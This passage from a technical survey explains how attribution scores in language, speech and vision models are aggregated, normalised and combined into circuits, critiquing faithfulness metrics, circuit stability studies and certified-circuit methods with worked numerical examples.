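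A higher correlation doesn't prove that the L2 norm identifies the words behind the classifier's decision. For gradient × input, the norm tends to be large when a token's embedding has large values, and a word and its translation may share that property however the classifier uses them. Zaman and Belinkov also ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. For gradient × input, the average drop was 0.29 with the mean and 0.31 with the L2 norm, a much smaller difference than that between their correlations, 0.06 and 0.72. They attribute the small difference to the deletion test itself, because removing words creates sentences unlike those the models were trained on, and the resulting noise may hide real differences. Alternatively, the L2 norm may make scores much more consistent but only slightly better at finding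 the words behind a decision.

They also compared the scores with words that human annotators had highlighted as important in English pairs. Gradient × input scored 0.40 with the mean and 0.65 with the L2 norm, where 1 is a perfect match. Annotators mark a word whether it supports the label or not, so the highlights have no sign and the test favours unsigned scores. That is appropriate for a claim like "these words matter to the classifier", but a researcher claiming "these words drive the spam class" needs the sign, which the L2 norm removes.

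All of these results come from one task, and the four languages were among those the models handled best. Averaged over all methods and settings, correlations were 0.36 to 0.41 for these languages but 0.14 to 0.27 for Thai, Swahili and Urdu.

### From tokens to words and phrases

Suppose a tokeniser splits "reimbursement" into three tokens that score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, while "refund" is one token that scores 0.5. Adding up each word's token scores ranks "reimbursement" higher (0.8 to 0.5), but taking the highest token score, as Rönnqvist and colleagues did for their web registers, ranks "refund" higher (0.5 to 0.3).

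The sum preserves the word's total contribution, but it can give higher scores to words, often long or rare ones, that the tokeniser splits into many pieces. Tokenisers also split words more finely in some languages than in others. The maximum removes most of the advantage of having many pieces, but it uses only one piece's score. It can also give a positive score to a word that lowers the output overall. For example, a word whose pieces score 0.4 and −0.5 gets 0.4.

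The same problem arises with any group of features. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents as both text and images, adds up the scores in each group and then scales the total down in proportion to the group's size, leaving the smallest group's total unchanged. Without this step, a large region of a page could outrank a small one simply because it contains more pixels. However, a paragraph in which every word matters a little may have a large total effect and still get a low scaled score, because scaling measures how concentrated a group's contribution is rather than how large it is.

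A researcher may also want to combine words into phrases, particularly when attribution methods disagree about single words. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested whether six methods agree more on phrases than on single words. They used one DistilBERT model trained for natural language inference and divided its test sentences into short, non-overlapping spans, such as "the ships" or "are unloading". They selected the most important tokens and counted a span as important if it contained at least one of them, rather than adding up the scores within each span.

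They selected tokens with a rule that Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens introduced in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023). The rule selects a token if its score is above the sentence's mean and higher than both neighbours' scores. For example, if six tokens score 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.28 and the rule selects the tokens with 0.6 and 0.3. A top-two cut would select 0.6 and 0.5, which are next to each other and may belong to the same phrase. The rule also lets the number of selected tokens vary between sentences.

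Average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. The measure equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index, so two disjoint selections score 0.5. The averages correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.22 for tokens and 0.38 for spans.

Methods are more likely to agree by chance on spans than on tokens, because a sentence has fewer spans. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. Measured agreement exceeds these baselines by 0.07 and 0.12, which makes spans look better. But they calculated the baselines for a fixed choice of four tokens per sentence, while their rule selects between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, depending on the method, which raises chance agreement. A later test in the same paper avoids this mismatch by comparing each method's scores with a shuffled copy of themselves under the same rule. Those baselines average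 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans, so the gain is about 0.03 for both. Most of the apparent advantage of spans seems to come from their higher chance agreement.

Integrated gradients did particularly badly in the shuffling test. Its token-level agreement with the other five methods was between 0.58 and 0.59, slightly below the 0.60 it reached with its own shuffled scores. Part of the problem was that negative scores lower the sentence's mean, so tokens with weak positive scores pass the cutoff. When the team used the mean of the positive scores instead, integrated gradients selected 3.5 tokens per sentence rather than 7.3, and all six methods beat their baselines.

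Even a real gain in agreement on spans would lose information about which word each method selected. The team looked at 1,963 two-word phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those gradient × input selected the determiner. Counting by span treats these 899 cases as agreement. That is reasonable for a finding about phrases, but it can't support a list of important words.

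### From audio samples to time windows

Speech has no natural equivalent of a token. A three-second recording at a standard rate of 16,000 samples a second has 48,000 samples, and a gradient-based method scores each one. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining these scores over longer windows makes them more reliable.

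They trained the speech model wav2vec2 nine times, with different random seeds, on each of several tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and recognising the action, object and location in a spoken command. All the classifiers were at least 99 per cent accurate, so they expected them to rely on similar parts of a recording. For each pair of runs, they measured the share of the top 20 per cent of scores that the two had in common, which would be about 0.2 by chance.

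They attributed each prediction to the raw waveform, to a spectrogram (the strength of each frequency over time) or to the features that wav2vec2's first layers extract from the waveform. Without aggregation, most combinations of method and input scored below 0.6. The highest median was about 0.7, for integrated gradients on the extracted features in the gender task, but scores for that combination varied widely between pairs of runs. LIME, which masks random combinations of segments and fits a simple model to the effects, was barely better than chance in most cases. The attribution method generally mattered more than the type of input.

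Aggregating the scores didn't help. The team either summed them within each 20-millisecond frame or averaged them over each word, using software to find where words begin and end. For the extracted features, agreement on the three command tasks stayed below 0.6 under every combination. The team had expected aggregation to help, because averaging normally smooths out small variations.

For the command tasks, however, agreement rose considerably when they masked whole words and measured the effect directly. Redundancy may explain the difference. Suppose a word lasts 400 milliseconds and the classifier can recognise it from any half of the sound. Masking one 10-millisecond piece then has no effect, because the other 39 pieces are enough. The 40 effects add up to zero, although masking the whole word would change the prediction. If noise makes the measured effects nonzero, their sum is only accumulated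 noise. Summing the effects of small masks therefore doesn't measure the same thing as masking the whole word, even though both produce one score per word.

Word masking didn't reliably help with gender or speaker identity, where the cues are probably spread over the whole recording. Its success on commands also calls for some caution, because the top 20 per cent of a five-word command is a single word, so two runs agree either completely or not at all. Shen and colleagues also measured whether runs agree with each other, and runs that agree could all be wrong.

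### When examples have different scales

Suppose each word now has one score per document. A classifier sorts complaints, and in document A "refund" scores 6 and "delay" scores 4. In document B they score 0.1 and 0.9. Which word matters more depends on the normalisation:

| Normalisation | Mean for "refund" | Mean for "delay" | Higher-ranked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 2.45 | "refund" |
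| L1: divide by the sum of absolute scores | 0.35 | 0.65 | "delay" |
| L2: divide by the square root of the sum of squares | 0.47 | 0.77 | "delay" |
| Rank within the document, 1 being highest | 1.5 | 1.5 | neither |

The raw mean shows which word contributes more to the classifier's output over these documents. Document A's scores total 10 and document B's total 1, so A has far more influence on the result. The L1 mean shows which word gets the larger share of a document's attribution on average, with each document counting equally. "Refund" gets 60 per cent of the attribution in A but only 10 per cent in B. Ranks ignore how far apart the scores are, and each word ranks first in one document.

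None of these is correct in general. If document A has larger scores because the classifier is more certain about it, a researcher who wants to explain the classifier's strongest decisions should probably keep the difference. If the scale reflects something irrelevant, it should go. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a reason of this second kind for using L1: the size of integrated-gradient scores depends on the scale of the model's embeddings. It divides each token's score φ_i by the total of the absolute scores,

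φ̂_i = φ_i / Σ_j |φ_j|

which removes the scale but keeps the sign.

Another version also discards the sign. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) attributes the match between a sentence and a picture to small patches of the picture, and uses the scores to predict where people look. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to one, which worked better than the alternatives the team tried that kept negative scores. But people can't look at something a negative amount, so the sign matters little in a test based on gaze, though it would be needed in a study of what counts against a class.

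The order of the steps matters too. The gaze study sets negative scores to zero before it combines patches into objects. Suppose a cup covers two patches that score 3 and −2, and a spoon covers two that score 1.5 and 0. If the researcher sets the negative score to zero first, the cup scores higher, 3 to 1.5. If she adds up the patches first, the spoon scores higher, 1.5 to 1. A reader can't work out the order from the description "we summed the scores and removed negative values".

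Normalised scores also depend on document length. The average absolute L1 score is 0.1 in a document of ten tokens and 0.001 in a document of 1,000. The gap is smaller with L2. If all scores in a document are equal, they are 0.32 in the short one and 0.03 in the long one. A word that appears mostly in short documents can therefore rank higher under either norm. Kamp and colleagues note that raw scores also tend to fall as sentences get longer. A fixed cut-off such as 0.1 then selects fewer tokens from long sentences merely because they are long. Multiplying each L1 score by the number of tokens in the document is a simple correction that makes the average absolute score 1 at any length.

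L1 normalisation gives every document equal weight, even when its raw scores are all close to zero. If "refund" scores 0.001 and "delay" 0.004 in a third document, L1 turns these into 0.2 and 0.8. When the method's error is about 0.005, these normalised scores are noise. A researcher can exclude documents whose total score falls below a minimum, but must then also justify the choice of minimum.

### When layers and components have different scales

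Scores from different parts of one model may also need rescaling. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes two ways to normalise attention heads' scores before ranking the heads. One divides each head's score by the total for its layer, and the other by the total for the whole model. Suppose two heads in layer 5 score 8 and 2, and two in layer 20 score 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by the model's total leaves the order unchanged, with both layer 5 heads ahead. Dividing by each layer's total gives 0.8 and 0.2 in layer 5, and 0.75 and 0.25 in layer 20, so the head that scored 0.3 moves up to second and the one that scored 2 drops to last.

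Normalising by layer makes sense if scores in one layer are large for reasons unrelated to importance. But it gives every layer the same total, even a layer that contributes almost nothing, so a researcher can't use the result to argue that importance is spread evenly over the layers.

Scores summed over a dataset also depend on how often a component is active. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures how strongly one subcomponent of a language model (the source) influences another (the target) by summing the effects over a dataset. It then divides by the source's total causal importance to get influence per occurrence. Suppose subcomponent P is active on 10 tokens in 1,000 and has an effect of 2 each time, while Q is active on 500 and has an effect of 0.1. Q has the larger total, 50 against 20, but P has 20 times as much influence when it is active. The paper also divides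 by the target's typical activation (its root mean square), because a target with large activations would otherwise seem to receive more influence from every source.

### When a ratio goes wrong

Another option is to divide each score by the total effect on that example, such as the difference between the output on the document and the output on the baseline. If all the scores are positive and sum to the total effect, this is the same as L1. With mixed signs, the results can be very different. Scores of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so dividing by the total gives 50 and −49, while L1 gives 0.51 and −0.49.

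Faithfulness, the share of the full model's response that a circuit reproduces, has the same weakness. Suppose a circuit has an effect of 9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the full model has effects of 10 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.9 and 5. Their mean is 2.95, which suggests that the circuit responds almost three times as strongly as the model. If we add the effects before dividing, we get 9.5/10.1, or 0.94.

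The ratio of sums is a weighted average of the two ratios, with weights proportional to the full model's effects. The first prompt gets 99 per cent of the weight and the second 1 per cent. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, because there was very little behaviour to explain on the second prompt. The mean of ratios gives the prompts equal weight, but one tiny denominator can dominate it, so it describes a typical prompt poorly.

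Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in the best-known circuit in a language model, the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The team that discovered the circuit had used the ratio of averages and reported that the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher values, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. Near-zero denominators are the likely cause, as in the circuits of Wu and colleagues.

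A faithfulness score well above 1 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which defines faithfulness as an average ratio, reports 0.20 for a circuit that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence and 3.48 for another. The second circuit might exceed the full model's effect on most sentences, or it might exceed it by a huge factor on a few sentences where that effect is tiny. A reader would need each sentence's numerator and denominator to tell which.

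Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, print these for three marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They looked for a separate circuit for each question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Performance here is the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the wrong ones:

| Question | Full model, original question | Full model, corrupted question | Circuit | Usual ratio | Bounded score |
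|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The usual ratio divides the circuit's change in score from the corrupted question by the full model's change. On question 1, the full model's score changes by only 0.12, so a modest error produces a ratio above 2. On question 2, the full model did better on the corrupted question, so its change is negative. The circuit's change is also negative, and dividing one by the other gives 1.32, which looks like a reasonable result.

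The bounded score in the last column is their proposed replacement. With M for the full model's performance on the original question, M′ for its performance on the corrupted one and C for the circuit's performance,

bounded score = 1 − min(|M − C| / |M − M′|, 1)

The bounded score penalises overshooting and undershooting equally and always lies between 0 and 1, so no single question can dominate an average. But it still divides by the same small number, and errors of very different sizes can both score 0. The circuit misses the full model's performance by 0.14 on question 1 and by 1.09 on question 3, and it scores 0 on both. In the example with effects of 10 and 0.1, the bounded scores are 0.9 and 0, with a mean of 0.45. The same circuit scores 2.95, 0.94 or 0.45, depending on the formula.

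The ratio of sums is usually the most sensible of the three for a claim about a whole dataset, but it can hide errors that cancel. A circuit with effects of 15 and 5 gets a perfect score of 1 if the full model's effects are 10 and 10. Dividing the total absolute error by the full model's total absolute effect exposes these errors, giving 0.5 for this circuit and 0.14 for the one that scored 0.94.

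## Combining the scores into one result

By this stage a study has a table of scores with one row for each unit and one column for each example. Two researchers who apply different aggregation and selection rules to the same table can produce lists of important units that don't overlap at all.

### Three heads, five prompts

Suppose three attention heads have these effects on five prompts:

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
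|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Which head comes first depends on the aggregation rule. The last column shows how often the same head comes first again in bootstrap datasets of five prompts:

| Rule | A | B | C | First | First again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 65% |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 62% |
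| Mean absolute value | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | C | 74% |
| Share of prompts with an absolute score of at least 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 80% | B | 67%, otherwise tied |

The mean suits a claim about total effect. Over the five prompts, A adds 10, B adds 5 and C adds nothing. But A leads only because of one prompt, and a bootstrap dataset omits that prompt 33 per cent of the time. In those datasets, A's mean is 0.

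The median describes a typical prompt and doesn't reflect what happens on fewer than half of them. People usually choose it because one extreme score can't move it far, but it isn't always more stable than the mean. C's median is 0 in the original data, 4 in 32 per cent of bootstrap datasets and −4 in another 32 per cent, because C has only one score between its two extremes.

The mean absolute value finds heads with strong effects in either direction, but noise raises it. If a head has no real effect and its scores are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2, its mean absolute value is about 1.6, which would put it ahead of B. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the average settles at 1.6 instead of 0. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids this problem but gives C a score of 0. Méloux and colleagues select connections this way in the experiments below,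 so a connection with scores like C's would be very unlikely to enter one of their circuits.

The last rule in the table is selection frequency, the share of examples on which a unit passes some test. The ranking depends heavily on the test. If only the head with the largest absolute score on each prompt passes, C passes on four prompts, A on one and B on none, so B drops from first to last.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case similar to head A. A sparse-autoencoder latent seemed important for indirect object identification when the researchers pooled its effect over all prompts. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one order, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The pooled effect was real, but it poorly described what the latent does on prompts with the other order.

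### Units that are missing from most examples

The sum and the mean rank heads in the same order because every head has a score on every prompt. They can rank words very differently, because most words are missing from most documents. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that a sum favours frequent words such as "the", which collect a little noise at each occurrence, while a mean favours words that occur once and happen to score highly.

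They worked with Anchor, a method that keeps one word in place, randomly replaces others, and calls the word an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same. One existing rule ranks words by the square root of the number of times they are anchors. Another divides that number by the word's occurrences. Their own rule assumes that some anchors are false and that false anchors are spread over words in the same way as ordinary occurrences. If a(w) is a word's share of all anchors, b(w) its share of all non-anchor occurrences, and α the probability that an anchor is genuine, then

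a(w) = α q(w) + (1 − α) b(w)

where q(w) is the word's share of the genuine anchors. The rule solves this for q(w) and ranks words by the result.

Here is an invented collection of toy reviews with 1,000 anchors and 99,000 other occurrences:

| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | Square root | Share of occurrences | q(w) if α = 0.5 | q(w) if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
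| "Christmas" | 100 | 60 | 7.7 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "zipline" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The square root puts "the" first and the share puts "zipline" first. With α = 0.5, the new rule puts "Christmas" first, which is probably what a reader would want. With α = 0.9, it puts "the" first again, because it treats most of the anchors as genuine. The researcher has to choose α, so its value belongs in the report along with the rule.

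To compare lists, Mor and colleagues deleted the top words from the documents one after another and measured the average drop in the probability of the class. In their example, a spam classifier for toy reviews, the words chosen by their method caused larger drops than those chosen by a plain sum or mean. Documents that contain none of the listed words stay unchanged, so a word has to be both influential and fairly common to do well. The test therefore suits a claim about the whole dataset, but it provides little evidence about which rule finds the words that matter in a particular document.

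Their method can also stop early and return the best words found so far. It processes documents in order of the classifier's confidence, so a list returned early mainly describes the most confident predictions. Other orders gave similar results in their tests, but the order might matter more on another dataset.

### Weighting scores by the right answer

None of these rules considers whether the model's predictions are any good. Integrated Gradient Correlation (IGC), the method that Lelièvre and Chen propose, does so by giving each example a weight that depends on its true output. For a model f that predicts a number, write y_i for the true output on example i, ȳ for the mean true output, and σ_f and σ_y for the standard deviations of the predictions and the true outputs. Then:

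IGC(u) = mean over i of [s(u, i) × (y_i − ȳ)] / (σ_f × σ_y)

The IGC values of all the units add up to the correlation between the predictions and the true outputs, because the integrated gradients on one example sum to the prediction minus a constant. Multiplying that constant by y_i − ȳ and averaging gives zero, so only the correlation remains.

Suppose A, B and C are the three inputs of such a model, with the same scores as before. If the true outputs are 3, 1, 3, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.67 and C gets all of it. If they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the correlation is 0.75 and A gets all of it. B gets zero whatever the true outputs are, because an input that adds the same amount to every prediction can't help the model tell examples apart. The median ranked B first. Both results are correct for what they measure, since B contributes to every prediction but not to the model's accuracy.

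Lelièvre and Chen used IGC to study which parts of the visual cortex carry information about a picture. They trained a network to predict a picture's contrast from brain scans of people looking at it, with a correlation of 0.56. Because IGC values add up, they could sum the values of all the points in a brain region to get one for the whole region, which they could not do with medians. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had a large positive value, while V2 and V3 had negative ones. A negative value means that a region's contribution tends to be higher when the true contrast is lower. Lelièvre and Chen think V2 and V3 correct overestimates from V1, though the negative values might also suggest that the model would do better without these two regions. Retraining the network without them would test this directly.

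IGC requires true outputs and scores that add up to the prediction. Activation patching effects often don't add up this way, for instance when either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. For classifiers, Lelièvre and Chen correlate the predicted probability of a class with a true value of 0 or 1, an approach they consider imperfect but effective in practice.

### How selection amplifies noise

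When a study selects units by their average scores, a small difference between averages can decide which units are included. Suppose two units have true means of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one of them can be in the top k. Their scores are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the study uses 100 examples. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √2 × 0.5/√100, or 0.071. The true difference is 0.71 standard errors, so the averages come out in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, this happens about 36 per cent of the time. Reducing the risk to 5 per cent would take about 540 examples with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 2,200 with a standard deviation of 1.

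Two units' scores on the same examples are often positively correlated, which reduces the standard error of the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.8, the 24 per cent falls to about 6 per cent. A researcher should therefore compute the standard error from the differences on each example, not from the two units' separate error bars.

Selection also inflates the scores of the selected units. If 144 heads have no effect and each head's average has an independent error of 0.05, the highest average will be about 0.13, and about three heads will pass a threshold of 0.1. A top-ten rule will return ten heads regardless. Choosing the heads on one half of the prompts and estimating their effects on the other half removes this inflation but makes the estimates noisier.

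### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured these problems in real circuits, starting with how much the scores of individual edges (connections between components) vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. Exact scores, from intervening on each edge separately, had a coefficient of variation (CV) near 0.5, while the approximate scores from edge attribution patching often had a CV above 1. The approximate scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact ones, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

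For a unit with a mean of 1, these CVs correspond to the standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 in the example above. Doubling the CV quadruples the number of prompts a study needs for the same relative precision. Even with enough prompts, the average converges to the mean of the approximate scores, which can differ from the exact effect.

The team then looked for whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using EAP-IG, a refined version of edge attribution patching. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and the date-range task known as Greater-Than. To select edges, the team started with the 30 that had the largest absolute scores and added more, up to 2,000, until the selection contained a path from the input to the output.

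They changed the prompts in three ways: by bootstrapping the original dataset, by generating fresh datasets, and by paraphrasing. Circuit error here is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The two columns on the right average over the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three changes:

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index, all results | Circuit error, all results | Jaccard index, shared five | Circuit error, shared five |
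|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

For two circuits of the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means they share 72 per cent of their edges, and 0.790 means they share 88 per cent.

The first two columns of results make paraphrasing look better than it is, because the team didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, on which the Llama circuits had errors of 0.74 to 0.80. On the model and task pairs tested with both methods, paraphrasing and fresh data give almost the same circuit error. Most of the remaining gap in the Jaccard index comes from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, where the index was 0.51 on fresh data and 0.85 on paraphrased prompts.

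GPT-2 small's agreement circuit also raises the averages for the bootstrap and for fresh data. Its Jaccard index was 1.00 in both cases, but the circuit has only one edge in the team's detailed results. Without this circuit, the averages fall to 0.50 for the bootstrap and 0.76 for fresh data.

An average can also hide large differences between pairs of circuits. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the bootstrap index averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs were nearly identical and others nearly disjoint. In GPT-2 small, the indices seemed to form several clusters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the method may be converging on a few distinct, stable circuits.

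### Why the bootstrap looks worst

Resampling one dataset changes the circuits more than generating new datasets does, which is surprising. The bootstrap usually imitates the variation between fresh samples well for an average, so two bootstrap averages should differ by about as much as two averages from fresh datasets of the same size. The difference may instead arise in the selection step. Repeated examples leave a bootstrap dataset with fewer distinct prompts, which could affect which edges are selected, and one lost edge can break the only path and force the rule to add many others.

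The source of the prompts is another possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues took their original datasets for indirect object identification and Greater-Than from earlier work, and used separate generators for new prompts. On indirect object identification, the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 0.69 both on the original dataset and under the bootstrap, but only 0.22 on fresh datasets. The high error therefore came with the original prompts, and resampling contributed little to it. Llama-3.2-1B shows the same pattern, with errors of 0.65, 0.66 and 0.15 respectively.

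This can't be the whole explanation. On Greater-Than, the errors were similar for original and fresh prompts, yet the bootstrap index was still much lower in both Llama models (0.42 against 0.74, and 0.33 against 0.51). It would be fairer to generate one dataset, bootstrap it, and compare the results with those from newly generated datasets of the same size. Until someone does this, 0.561 is reasonable evidence that circuits from these datasets are unstable, but weak evidence that bootstrapping is a harsher test than collecting new data.

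Differences in averaging may explain why the paraphrase result also seems to conflict with the finding by Wu and colleagues that circuits depend on the template. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts or templates, whereas Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for each paraphrased dataset. If every dataset mixes phrasings in similar proportions, the averages will be similar even when each phrasing uses its own mechanism. The paraphrase results also do not cover subject–verb agreement, the task on which the templates fell into two separate groups.

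Circuits can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues intervened by adding noise to the token embeddings. As they increased the noise, the circuits at first became less accurate and less stable. Above a noise amplitude of 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

### Reading the comparison of sum and median

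Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the analysis, including whether to combine an edge's scores by their sum or their median. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, they compared circuits with the most central of the seven they found for the task, which they call the median circuit. With the same patching method, the circuit from the sum has a Jaccard index of 0.571 with this median circuit, and the circuit from the median has 0.086. The name "median circuit" doesn't refer to the median of an edge's scores, and on this task the median circuit comes from a sum with a different intervention.

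The central circuit has 28 edges and the sum circuit has 16, so their Jaccard index of 0.571 (16/28) means that the central circuit contains all of the sum circuit. The median circuit has 10 edges, and its index of 0.086 with the central circuit means that those two share 3 edges. The median and sum circuits can therefore share at most 3 edges, so their Jaccard index is between 0 and 0.13 (3/23).

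In the other cases with both rules, one of the two circuits is itself the central one, so the table gives the comparison directly:

| Model and task | Edges, sum | Edges, median | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 10 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0.84 |
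| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The aggregation rule made no difference in GPT-2 small but changed most of the circuit in three of the five Llama cases. A researcher who tried both rules only on GPT-2 small would have concluded that the choice doesn't matter.

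Circuit error is the same for both rules to two decimal places in all seven cases, so it can't be used to tell which rule is better. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it hardly depends on the circuit. With patching as the intervention, five different circuits for indirect object identification, with 3 to 12 edges, all have an error of 0.69. Circuits this small may have so little effect that the error mostly reflects the patched-in activations. Measuring the error of an empty circuit, or of random circuits of the same size, would provide a null baseline.

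A low Jaccard index can also come from a difference in size alone. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, one scoring method led to a circuit of 448 edges, which had an index of 0.016 with the central circuit of 7 edges. The large circuit contains every edge of the small one, since 7/448 is 0.016. Reporting the number of shared edges and the size of each circuit would keep readers from mistaking such a low index for disagreement.

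When several analyses disagree, a researcher can combine them by selection frequency. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 circuits in GPT-2 small, which they found by varying the data and the analysis together. Of 32,491 possible edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. A cut-off of 10 per cent of the circuits keeps 231 edges, and a cut-off of 30 per cent keeps 94. At 80 per cent, four edges remain according to their list of the most frequent edges, although a caption gives seven. Some edges are much more dependable than others, but the size of the final circuit still depends on the chosen cut-off.

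### Voting over subsamples

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn selection frequency into a method with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after a correction for sampling error. If the algorithm leaves it out in more than a share τ, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out without certifying it as outside.

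The guarantee rests on a simple observation. Changing an example can't affect a run that deletes it. If someone changes r examples, a share p^r of the runs delete all of them, so a component's vote can fall by at most 1 − p^r. A component with a vote above τ therefore keeps its majority for any r up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. One changed image can lower a vote of 95 per cent to 55 per cent at worst, but two could lower it to 31 per cent.

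The paper states that the certified circuit stays the same after up to r changes, but the proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. A component whose vote falls from 95 to 55 per cent still has a majority, but it no longer passes the threshold of 0.95, so a new run would drop it. The proof also does not cover components on which the method abstained, so these could enter the circuit after a change.

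For language tasks, the guarantees look much stronger, with r as high as 59 for a dataset of 100 prompts. They come from deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37 per cent of runs. The lowest threshold in these experiments is 85 per cent of the votes, and a component must win in some of the empty runs to exceed it. These guarantees therefore depend on what the code does with an empty dataset.

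Certification also favours units that have an effect on nearly every prompt. Suppose the base algorithm selects any head with a mean of at least 0.5 on the prompts that remain, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.9. Among the three heads from the start of this section, B receives 92 per cent of the votes, A receives 40 per cent and C receives 31 per cent. Leaving sampling error aside, the certified circuit contains only B. This is sensible if the goal is to find heads that work on nearly every prompt. But it excludes A, which had the largest total effect, because that effect is concentrated on one prompt and could equally be a rare mechanism or a fluke.

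In GPT-2 small, certified and ordinary circuits both answered all held-out test prompts correctly on three tasks, but the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. The comparison is somewhat generous, since the team tried nine settings per task and reported the most accurate. For the image network ResNet-101, certified circuits raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.95 at about half the size. However, each of these circuits belongs to one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 1.00 on crocodiles. Two results suggest such a bias. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network scored 0.07 and the certified circuits scored 0.94. On ImageNet-O, whose images show objects from none of the network's classes, the certified circuits scored 0.98. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much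 of the gain comes from recognising the class.

A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs was more accurate than a single run but less accurate than certification, which adds the threshold. The extra computation is small when the base algorithm averages scores over examples. Anani and colleagues saved each image's scores and recombined them, so 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds instead of 1,007. Any study that keeps its table of scores can run an ordinary bootstrap in the same way with almost no extra computation.

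Finally, they repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on each of 100 image classes and found an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. They varied only which images each run deleted, but they present this agreement as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues reported. With 1,000 runs, a vote near 95 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so close agreement is expected. The result shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the votes on a given dataset.

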